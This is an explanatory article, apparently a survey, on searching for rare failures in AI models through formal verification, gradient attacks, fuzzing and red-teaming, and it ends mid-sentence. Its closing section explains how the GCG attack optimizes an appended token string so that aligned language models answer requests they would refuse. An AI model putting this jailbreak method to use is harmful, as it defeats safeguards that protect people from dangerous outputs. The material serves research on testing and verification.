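# Finding rare failures in AI models: complete search, gradient attacks, fuzzing and learned red-teaming

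## What is a rare failure, and what are the ways to search for one?

A rare failure is a case where an AI model does something it must not do, although it behaves well on almost everything else. A program that steers aircraft away from each other may give good advice in every position its makers test but bad advice in one they didn't. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then answer it. Ordinary testing counts a model's mistakes on a sample of inputs, so it tends to miss rare failures. Researchers have therefore borrowed or invented other ways to look for them.

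Most search methods fall into four families. Complete search comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs. Given enough time, it either finds a failing input or proves that none exists. Gradient attacks, which come from machine learning, use calculus to work out which small change to an input pushes the model towards a failure, make the change, and repeat. Fuzzing, an old method of software testing, runs the system on many mutated inputs and keeps those that reveal something new. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it, and in learned red-teaming an AI model writes the attacks.

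### Property, region and counterexample

Here, a model is a function that maps an input to an output. Most of the models covered are neural networks, which alternate weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the weights, and the search for failures starts once they are fixed.

Calling something a failure takes a rule. A property is a condition that the model's output must satisfy for every input in some stated set, and that set is the input region. A counterexample is an input in the region on which the model violates the property. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write all this with a single score h(x), computed from the model's output, and a region C. The property is then

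$$h(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } C,$$

and any x in C with h(x) at or below zero refutes it. In their test problems a network sorts inputs into classes. The region holds every input that differs from a given one by at most a small amount ε in each coordinate, and h is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a smaller case still: the model returns its input unchanged, the region is all numbers within 0.1 of 1, and the property demands an output of at least 1. The input 0.99 is a counterexample. Nobody needs a clever search for that one, since about half the region fails.

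The choice of region matters as much as the choice of property. A proof about small changes to one photograph does not cover any other photograph. For a language model, the region consists of text made of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it grows very quickly with the length of the text. The small model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10^47 possible strings of ten tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

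Properties of text are also hard to check, because no formula can determine whether a reply contains, for example, usable instructions for making a poison. Searchers therefore rely on a judge, which is a rule, a classifier or another model that labels outputs as failures or not. In some experiments, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) counted a reply as useful instructions for a dangerous substance if it contained a chosen keyword. This rule is easy to apply, but it can count useless replies that contain the keyword and miss useful ones that don't.

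### A toy network with one narrow failure

A very small network makes the definitions concrete. Its input x is a number between 0 and 1, the region is that whole interval, and the network is safe when h is above 0:

$$h(x) = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - 1000\,(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.7) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7-x))\big)$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the most familiar of the simple nonlinear functions inside neural networks. It returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0.

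The outputs of the two inner ReLUs add up to the distance between x and 0.7. For example, they are 0.2 and 0 at x = 0.9, and 0 and 0.3 at x = 0.4. The network multiplies this distance by 1000 and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a positive number only if x is within 0.001 of 0.7. Everywhere else, the outer ReLU returns zero and h stays at 0.5. Within that range, h drops in a narrow V to −0.5 at x = 0.7.

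The network fails where the outer ReLU returns 0.5 or more:

$$1 - 1000\,|x-0.7| \ge 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |x - 0.7| \le 0.0005$$

So the counterexamples are exactly the inputs between 0.6995 and 0.7005. At x = 0.7003, for example, the outer ReLU returns 0.7 and h is −0.2. The interval is 0.001 wide in a region of width 1, so an input drawn uniformly at random from the region has a one in a thousand chance of failing.

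With only three ReLUs, the network breaks into a handful of cases that a complete search can check exactly. A gradient attack has no slope to follow on the network's long flat stretches, and a few hundred random inputs will more likely than not all pass. The example is artificial, but Zhou and colleagues trained networks with planted counterexamples that standard gradient attacks failed to find.

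### Does a failure exist, and how likely is it?

People often confuse the question of whether such a network has any counterexample in the region with the question of how probable a failure is when inputs come from a particular distribution.

The toy network has counterexamples no matter who uses it, but the probability of failure depends on the inputs users send. It is 0.1% if inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval, 5% if they are spread evenly between 0.69 and 0.71, and zero if nobody ever sends a number above 0.5. A failure is therefore rare only relative to a specified distribution of inputs.

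Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, made the case for asking about probability. With p(x) for the distribution of inputs, and the toy network's sign convention, the quantity they wanted is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \int \mathbf{1}[h(x) \le 0]\; p(x)\, dx,$$

where the bracketed term is 1 on a counterexample and 0 elsewhere. Their complaint about the existence question was that a bare "yes" gives no idea how bad the network is, while a "no" can cost more computation than anyone can afford. Take a network that classifies objects in front of a self-driving car. Training one that never errs is almost certainly infeasible, they argued, and most applications tolerate some risk anyway, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure lies below a threshold.

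That argument holds as long as the inputs come from the assumed distribution, but an attacker does not draw inputs at random. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) argues that very rare inputs matter because a change in the distribution can make them far more common, especially when an adversary chooses the change, as with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Which question to ask depends mostly on whether someone is looking for the failure. If someone is, whether the failure exists and how hard it is to find matter more than its probability under the assumed distribution.

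A failure can exist even when the probability of drawing it is zero. If we replace the 0.5 in the toy formula with 1, the only counterexample left is the single point x = 0.7, where h is exactly 0, and a uniform random draw hits that point with probability zero. Webb and colleagues treat a probability of exactly zero as equivalent to a verified network, which is therefore only nearly right.

Both questions are hard in general. Deciding whether an unsafe input exists is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so probably no algorithm can do it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) studies the problem of counting the unsafe inputs in the region. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that this problem is complete for #P, the counting counterpart of NP. They nevertheless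 compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on failure probabilities for small networks, so a claim about probability can also be proved.

### Rare across inputs, or rare across samples

Unlike the toy network, a chatbot usually gives different outputs when it receives the same input repeatedly. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. One prompt has an enormous number of possible replies, and a few of them may be failures.

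Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled output to that query shows a given behavior. Suppose one model fails on every reply to one prompt in a million and never on any other prompt, while another model fails in one reply out of a million on any prompt. Their failure rates are identical when averaged over prompts and replies. An attacker who finds the first model's bad prompt can reuse it, and a developer who finds it can train the model on it. The second model has no bad prompt to find, and anyone who samples a million replies can expect to see about one failure. Finding the first model's failure therefore requires trying new prompts, but repeating a single prompt works just as well for finding the second's.

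Researchers have mostly studied one kind at a time. Wu and Hilton removed the randomness from the output by having their models always choose the highest-scoring token. They then asked how often a random input produces a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same set-up. Yang and colleagues instead held the prompt fixed and studied failures that come from sampling alone, some as rare as one in a billion. They also point out that finding an input that elicits a failure does not establish how often the failure happens.

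Real language models mix the two kinds. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, including jailbreaks that look as if they do not work. Small chances add up. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If each of a thousand queries has a 0.001 probability of eliciting a behavior, the behavior has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, even though the probability for any single query looks low.

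This is why rarity offers little comfort at the scale on which companies now deploy these models. OpenAI (2025) reported that users sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If one message in a million led to a failure, that would be

$$2{,}500{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2{,}500 \text{ failures a day.}$$

The service has since grown from over 500 million users in that report to 1.2 billion a week in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues. If a model fails on one query in a million, a test of that size will almost always show zero failures.

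The multiplication is crude, because most messages have nothing to do with dangerous subjects and many failures are harmless. Rare failures are more worrying in agents, which are models that act on their own by running code or moving money. Yang and colleagues give the example of a single run that deletes a production database. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also starts from severe failures that become significant only at deployment scale.

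### The four families compared

What a search can establish depends on whether its method is sound and complete. Boetius and colleagues call a verification algorithm sound if it produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. It passes lower and upper limits on the input through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on h. If the lower limit on h is above zero, the property holds. If zero lies between the limits, the method gives no answer.

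| Family | Access it needs | What guides it | Can it prove absence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete search | The weights and architecture; for plain enumeration, only the ability to run the model on every input | Computed bounds that rule out whole parts of the region | Yes, for the stated property and region, if it finishes |
| Gradient attacks | The weights, in order to compute derivatives | The slope of a loss with respect to the input | No |
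| Fuzzing | The ability to run the model many times; some fuzzers also read its internal activations | Whether a mutated input reveals something new | No |
| Learned red-teaming | The ability to send prompts and read replies, plus a judge | What the attacking model has learned, and the judge's verdicts | No |

Gradient attacks, fuzzing and learned red-teaming cannot prove that a model has no failures, because they try only some inputs and compute nothing that covers the rest. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) calls such a method a "falsifier", which can refute a property but never establish it, and reserves "verifier" for a method that can do both. Zhou and colleagues note that verifiers often begin with a gradient attack, because if it finds a counterexample with little computation, there is no need to attempt a proof.

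The single "yes" in the table describes the algorithm, and a program that implements it can still have bugs. Zhou and colleagues write that in the 2023 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, the team behind the verifier Marabou reported a successful proof for every problem in a set built on vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network. No other entrant had found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an outside solver that Marabou relied on.

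## How does complete search work?

The simplest complete search is enumeration, which runs the model on every input in the region and checks each output. If the region is finite and the model always gives the same output for the same input, enumeration either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists.

Checking every input stops being practical when there are too many of them. A digital image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attacker can raise or lower each of six pixels in a gray image by one step, or leave it unchanged, each pixel has three possible values, so there are 3^6 = 729 images to check. Researchers often test verifiers on small images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels. If the attacker can change every pixel in the same way, there are 3^784 images, or about 10^374.

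A region of real numbers, like the toy network's interval from 0 to 1, has infinitely many inputs, so we can only enumerate a grid of them. Suppose we test the 334 multiples of 0.003 in the interval. The network passes on every one, because its failures all lie between 0.6995 and 0.7005, and the nearest grid points are 0.699 and 0.702. This proves the network is safe if it only ever receives multiples of 0.003, but it establishes nothing about other inputs.

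Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when a grid is fine enough. They explore the region around an image in steps, and call a step minimal if it does not jump over a point whose class differs from the classes at both of its ends. An exhaustive search in minimal steps finds a misclassification if the region contains one. The toy network's step from 0.699 to 0.702 is not minimal, because it jumps over a failure. But to know that a step is minimal, we more or less have to know already what lies inside it, and Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal steps is not practical. Their tool instead makes the steps finer as it goes, which they justify by noting that pixels take whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, classify this kind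 of discretized search as incomplete.

### A ReLU network is made of linear pieces

Solvers can deal with infinitely many inputs at once because each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. Once we fix the state of every ReLU in a network, only weighted sums of weighted sums are left, so the output h is a linear function of the input, w·x + b. The inputs that produce a given pattern of states are also easy to describe, because ReLU j is on exactly when some linear function of x is at least zero.

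For each pattern, the lowest value of h is therefore the solution of

$$\min_{x \in C}\; w \cdot x + b \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_j(x) \ge 0 \text{ for each ReLU that is on}, \quad z_j(x) \le 0 \text{ for each that is off},$$

where z_j is the input to ReLU number j. If the region C has flat sides, this is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve in polynomial time. If the minimum for any pattern is zero or less, the input that attains it is a counterexample. If the minimum is positive for every pattern that can occur, the property holds.

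The toy network has three ReLUs. Call ReLU(x − 0.7) the right ReLU, since it is on to the right of 0.7, call ReLU(0.7 − x) the left one, and call the one around them the outer ReLU. That makes 2^3 = 8 patterns. But the left and right ReLUs receive the same number with opposite signs, so one is on exactly when the other is off. (At x = 0.7 both receive zero, and either label gives the same output.) Only four patterns remain:

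| Left | Right | Outer | Inputs | h | Lowest h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | off | 0 to 0.699 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| on | off | on | 0.699 to 0.7 | −0.5 + 1000(0.7 − x) | −0.5 |
| off | on | on | 0.7 to 0.701 | −0.5 + 1000(x − 0.7) | −0.5 |
| off | on | off | 0.701 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear programs for the two middle rows both return x = 0.7, where h is −0.5. The width of the failing interval doesn't affect them, and the search would have the same four cases if the interval were a million times narrower.

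The approach also covers some operations other than ReLUs. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) points out that max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so a solver for ReLUs can also handle layers that take the largest of several numbers. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid are harder because no finite set of linear pieces reproduces them exactly.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns. A network with 300 ReLUs is tiny by modern standards, but it can have about 2 × 10^90 patterns, so a practical solver can check only a very small fraction of them individually.

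### Reluplex: repair first, split later

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly corrects any that are outside their limits. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output y, and lets them temporarily violate y = ReLU(z). It corrects these violations along with the values that are outside their limits.

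Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). They ask whether the output can be 0.5 or more when x is between 0 and 1. The ReLU inputs are z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, their outputs are y₁ and y₂, and all the variables start at zero.

1. The network's output has to be at least 0.5, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5.
2. Now y₁ and y₂ no longer add up to the output, so it raises y₁ to 0.5.
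3. Now y₁ is not the ReLU of z₁, which is still zero, so it raises z₁ to 0.5.
4. Since z₁ has to equal x, it sets x to 0.5.
5. Since z₂ has to equal −x, it sets z₂ to −0.5. The ReLU of −0.5 is zero, which y₂ already is.

Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex never had to ask whether either ReLU was on or off.

Repairs often undo each other, so when Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into a case where that ReLU is on and a case where it is off. It also keeps tightening the limits on every variable. These limits can determine whether other ReLUs are on or off without a split. If a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, the case is impossible and the search backs out of it. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits determined the state of all the rest.

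Reluplex was tested on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, built as a prototype for a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid each other. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad answer somewhere in a continuous space. One property required the advice "strong right" whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved it in about five hours, with 58,914 splits. Another property required the network to either repeat its last advice or report no conflict when that advice was "weak left" and the aircraft are far apart in height. Reluplex found an input that violates this property after about eleven hours and 116,697 splits. It ran out of time on another property.

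Reluplex answered all eight of a set of simpler questions about these networks. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, answered three within four hours. According to its logs, it was quick when it could avoid splitting and timed out whenever it could not. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reports that the verifier Marabou has since superseded Reluplex.

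A solver that answers yes or no can also find the nearest failure to a given input. Carlini and colleagues had Reluplex check for a counterexample within some distance of the input, then narrowed the distance by binary search. For x = 0.5 on the toy network, the search would converge to 0.1995, the distance to the edge of the failing interval.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng and colleagues did use a general solver, but gave it a better description of the problem. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take one ReLU with input z and output y, and suppose we already know that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Add a switch s that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. The ReLU is then equivalent to

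$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,s, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1-s), \qquad s \in \{0,1\}.$$

If s = 0, the third constraint makes y zero, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If s = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. For the toy network's outer ReLU, l is −999 and u is 1, so the last two constraints are y ≤ s and y ≤ z + 999(1 − s).

To verify a whole network, we write these constraints for every ReLU, add the limits of the input region and the weighted sums that connect the layers, and require h ≤ 0. Any solution contains a counterexample. If the solver proves there is no solution, the property holds.

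The numbers l and u matter a great deal. The solver begins by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Eliminating s from the constraints leaves y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and

$$y \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

On a graph of y against z, these three lines enclose a triangle around the bent line of the true ReLU. The triangle is very loose for the toy network's outer ReLU. At z = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 0.999. Tighter limits on z shrink the triangle, and if z can't change sign within them, the ReLU is stable and needs no switch.

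Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with limits that are quick to compute, and do more computation only for ReLUs whose state is still undecided. In one image classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 could change state on average when each pixel moved by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. In a network with the same design but different training, about 546 could change state, and the solver took 136 seconds. When they calculated the limits over all possible images instead of just the permitted changes to one image, the solver explored an average of 650 cases on the first network, up from about 2.

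### Bound propagation

Solving thousands of linear programs is slow, so most current verifiers use a faster method, which is to pass bounds through the network layer by layer. Interval arithmetic is the crudest version. On the toy network's full interval from 0 to 1, the right ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.3 and the left one between 0 and 0.7. Their sum is then between 0 and 1, so the outer ReLU receives between −999 and 1 and outputs between 0 and 1. That puts h between −0.5 and 0.5, a range too wide to settle whether the property holds.

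A single pass of the same calculation proves that the interval from 0 to 0.5, which is half the region, is safe. The right ReLU receives at most −0.2, so it is off. The left one outputs at least 0.2, so the outer ReLU receives at most 1 − 200 = −199 and is also off. Therefore h is exactly 0.5 throughout the interval.

Intervals are loose because they ignore that everything depends on the same x. The inputs to the left and right ReLUs always add up to zero, but their separate intervals only show that the sum is between −1 and 1. CROWN uses linear functions as bounds instead of numbers. As *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes, it starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each unstable ReLU with a straight line above or below it, whichever keeps the bound valid. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line is y = αz, which is a valid lower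 bound for every α between 0 and 1.

On the toy network, with y and z marked L, R and O for the left, right and outer ReLUs, the calculation is short:

$$h = 0.5 - y_O \;\ge\; 0.5 - \frac{z_O + 999}{1000} \;=\; -0.5 + y_L + y_R \;\ge\; -0.5 + (\alpha_R - \alpha_L)(x - 0.7)$$

The lowest value of the last expression on the interval is a valid lower bound on h for any choice of the two α's, but some choices give a tighter bound. With α_R = 1 and α_L = 0, the bound is −1.2, which occurs at x = 0. If the α's are equal, the slope is zero and the bound is −0.5, the true minimum. Verifiers improve the α's with a few steps of gradient ascent, and they can stop after any step because every choice gives a valid bound.

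### Branch and bound

If the bounds leave a region undecided, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the region into parts and computes new bounds for each. The verifier discards any part whose lower bound on h is above zero and splits the rest again.

Suppose we repeatedly halve the toy network's interval, compute bounds with interval arithmetic, and run the network on the midpoint of the part that remains. The first cut rules out everything below 0.5, and the second rules out everything above 0.75. After nine cuts, only the part from about 0.6992 to 0.7012 is undecided. Its midpoint, roughly 0.7002, is a counterexample.

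Halving works well with one input, but halving the range of each of 784 pixels just once would make 2^784 parts. Verifiers therefore tend to split on the inputs when there are few of them and on the ReLUs in larger networks. PyRAT, one of the verifiers described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), does this. Splitting on a ReLU means considering the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. The ReLU is linear in each case, so we no longer need the triangle. If we split on the toy network's outer ReLU, the "off" case immediately gives h = 0.5, and only the "on" case needs more work.

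Bound propagation has a weakness here, which is that plain CROWN uses the limits on x but ignores the conditions that the splits have added. Consider the pattern where the right and outer ReLUs are on and the left one is off. In this case h = −0.5 + 1000(x − 0.7), and since x is at least 0.7, the minimum is −0.5. If we forget about that condition and minimize over the whole interval from 0 to 1, we get −700.5, at x = 0. To repair this, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple β ≥ 0 of the quantity that the split requires to be nonnegative:

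$$h \;\ge\; -0.5 + 1000\,(x - 0.7) - \beta\,(x - 0.7)$$

This is valid wherever x ≥ 0.7, because subtracting something nonnegative can only lower the right-hand side. With β = 1000, the slope cancels and the bound is −0.5 again. In a real network, each split has its own β, and the verifier tunes the β's together with the α's. Without a correction like this, a search can run out of ReLUs to split and still have a bound below zero for a case that is safe or cannot occur, so it would not be complete.

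The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines these parts. It bounds many cases in parallel on a graphics processor, which linear-program solvers cannot easily do. Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a thousand times over branch and bound with such solvers. The order of the splits also matters, and one common rule is to estimate how much each possible split would raise the lower bound and choose the one with the largest estimated increase. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses the mixed-integer encoding, with limits from bound propagation.

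### Why the worst case is exponential

All of these techniques depend on discarding most cases early, and nobody expects to find one that always can, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for finding counterexamples in every ReLU network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of attempts. The problem is also NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check.

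A pattern of on and off states works as a solution that is quick to check, because a single linear program can determine whether the pattern contains a failure. Katz and colleagues had proposed using the failing input itself. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) objected that this input might have too many digits to write down in reasonable time, then proved that whenever a failing input exists, a short one does too.

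Both papers show that the problem is hard by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on includes a set of test problems, SAT ReLU, built in this way. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and "not P" becomes 1 − P. The network has one hidden layer and two outputs. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs c + 2v ReLUs. One way to write outputs with the required behavior is

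$$F(x) = 1 - \sum_{\text{clauses}} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{sum of the clause's three terms}), \qquad G(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{v} \Big( \tfrac12 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac12) \Big).$$

A clause's ReLU outputs 0 if at least one of its three terms is true, because the terms then add up to 1 or more, and it outputs 1 if all three are false. So for inputs of 0 and 1, F reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The two ReLUs for each variable add up to its distance from ½, so G is zero if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. A counterexample to the property "no input gives both F ≥ 1 and G ≤ 0" is therefore a solution of the puzzle, and a proof of the property is a proof that the puzzle has no solution.

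For example, the formula "(P or Q or R) and (not P or not Q or not R)" becomes a network with eight ReLUs. The input P = 1, Q = 0, R = 0 gives F = 1 and G = 0, so it is a counterexample, and it solves the puzzle. If all three inputs are 1, the second clause fails and F is 0. If all three are ½, F is 1 but G is 1.5, so the input is not a counterexample. Without G, setting every input to ½ would appear to solve every such puzzle. The original proof by Katz and colleagues had a gap here because its check for values near 0 and 1 also accepted values in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced that check with one that works.

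SAT ReLU has 100 such networks, half with a solution and half without, and each has up to 100 variables. With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 possible true/false assignments. The networks are very simple, so the difficulty does not come from depth. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. It also remains NP-hard in deeper networks whose weights take only three different values. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. This fits Tjeng and colleagues' observation that solving time depends much more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the total number.

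The worst-case result means that no one can promise in advance that a complete search will finish, but not every network is hard. For the five properties that it settled on a single aircraft network each, Reluplex needed between about 59,000 and 550,000 splits, not 10^90.

### Complete methods, and methods that may answer "unknown"

A complete verifier with a time limit can stop without an answer. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and gave α,β-CROWN 60,000 properties to check, with 1,000 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of these checks timed out, including 14% of those on one network. Given enough time, a complete method will settle the question, rounding errors aside.

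More time does not help a method that is sound but not complete. Suppose a network computes 0.5 + (x − 0.7) + (0.7 − x). It always outputs 0.5, so it is safe, but interval arithmetic on the region from 0 to 1 bounds the output only between −0.5 and 1.5 and returns "unknown". CROWN would prove this network safe immediately, but its bounds can be too loose on networks with unstable ReLUs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, looks for a counterexample with a gradient attack, then tries CROWN, then CROWN with tuned α's, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It does not split cases, and it returns "unknown" both for safe networks whose bounds are too loose and for unsafe networks whose failures the attack missed.

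A method can also give a definite answer without being sound. SobolBox, another entry, samples inputs spread across the region and uses optimization to look for the most extreme outputs. If the range it observes contains no violation, it may report the property as proved. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The observed range may be narrower than the true one, so if every sample and optimization run misses a narrow V like the toy network's, SobolBox can report an unsafe network as safe.

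## How do gradient attacks work, and why do they miss failures?

A gradient attack tests only the inputs along a path, computed one step at a time, whereas a complete search has to account for every input in the region. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that rises as the model comes closer to failing. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists how fast the loss would change if each coordinate of the input rose slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's weights, but an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. Computing one gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once, even if the input has thousands of pixels.

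### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_C\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big),$$

where L is the loss and α is the step size. The sign function replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0, so every coordinate that has a slope moves by exactly α. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) The symbol Π_C stands for projection: if a step leaves the region C, the attack moves to the nearest point inside it. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50 and may change by at most 0.03. If a step takes it to 0.54, projection pulls it back to 0.53.

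For the toy network, we can use −h as the loss. Suppose the attack starts at x = 0.6992, where h is 0.3, with a step size of 0.0002. The first step reaches 0.6994, where h is 0.1. The second reaches 0.6996, which is a counterexample because h is −0.1. With a step size of 0.01, the first step would jump over the failures to 0.7092. The network is flat there, so the attack would stay there.

The path also depends on where it starts, so attackers usually run PGD from several random points in the region. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

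A loss that is 1 when the model errs and 0 otherwise has no slope for the attack to follow. Attacks on classifiers therefore tend to use cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This loss rises smoothly as p falls.

### What AutoAttack adds

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's misses to its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps to explore the region. At set checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point it has found.

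Cross-entropy goes wrong when a model is very confident. If the correct class leads by 200 points in the scores that the network turns into probabilities, a wrong class gets a probability of about 10^−87. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, and the gradient becomes zero as well. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio. For an input that the model classifies correctly, with its class scores in descending order z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, the new loss is

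$$-\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}.$$

Scores of 10, 6 and 2 give a loss of −0.5, and so do scores of 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant never changes which class has the highest score, and with this loss it no longer makes the gradient vanish.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first two run Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with a version of the new loss that targets one wrong class at a time. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest failure instead of the highest loss. *Minimally Distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, notes that random restarts help especially against models trained for robustness. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. If any of the four finds a failure near an image, AutoAttack counts the image as broken.

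Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 defended image classifiers. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. For all but one model, it was lower than the defense's designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On one model, Auto-PGD left a robust accuracy of 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and zero with the new loss. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks each trailed the best attack by 59 points or more on at least one model.

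### From pixels to tokens

We can raise a pixel by 0.01, but we cannot do that to a token. A language model does convert each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a point slightly away from one token's embedding is generally not the embedding of any other token. Attackers therefore use the gradient to guess which swaps would help. If e_i is the embedding of the token at position i and e_v is that of a possible replacement v, then

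$$\text{change in loss} \approx \nabla_{e_i} L \cdot (e_v - e_i).$$

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) contrasts this with running the model on each swap, which is exact but slow. It also describes a hybrid that uses the estimates to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on those.

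Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, is the best-known attack of this kind. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, add a string of tokens to the end of a request that the model would normally refuse. They then repeat four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the added string.
2. For each position, list the k tokens with the best estimates.
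3. Make a batch of candidates, each of which changes one randomly chosen position to a random token from its list.
4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.

GCG minimizes the loss, which here falls as the attack gets closer to success. A 20-token string drawn from GPT-2's vocabulary has about a million possible single-token swaps. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used a set-up that comes to 513 evaluations per model at each of 500 steps, so each step tests only a tiny share of the swaps exactly.

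GCG also needs a loss, and a judge's verdict on a whole reply is a poor one. As *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) explains, calculating a gradient through the reply means going back through one run of the model for every token in it. Attackers therefore choose an opening for the reply and minimize

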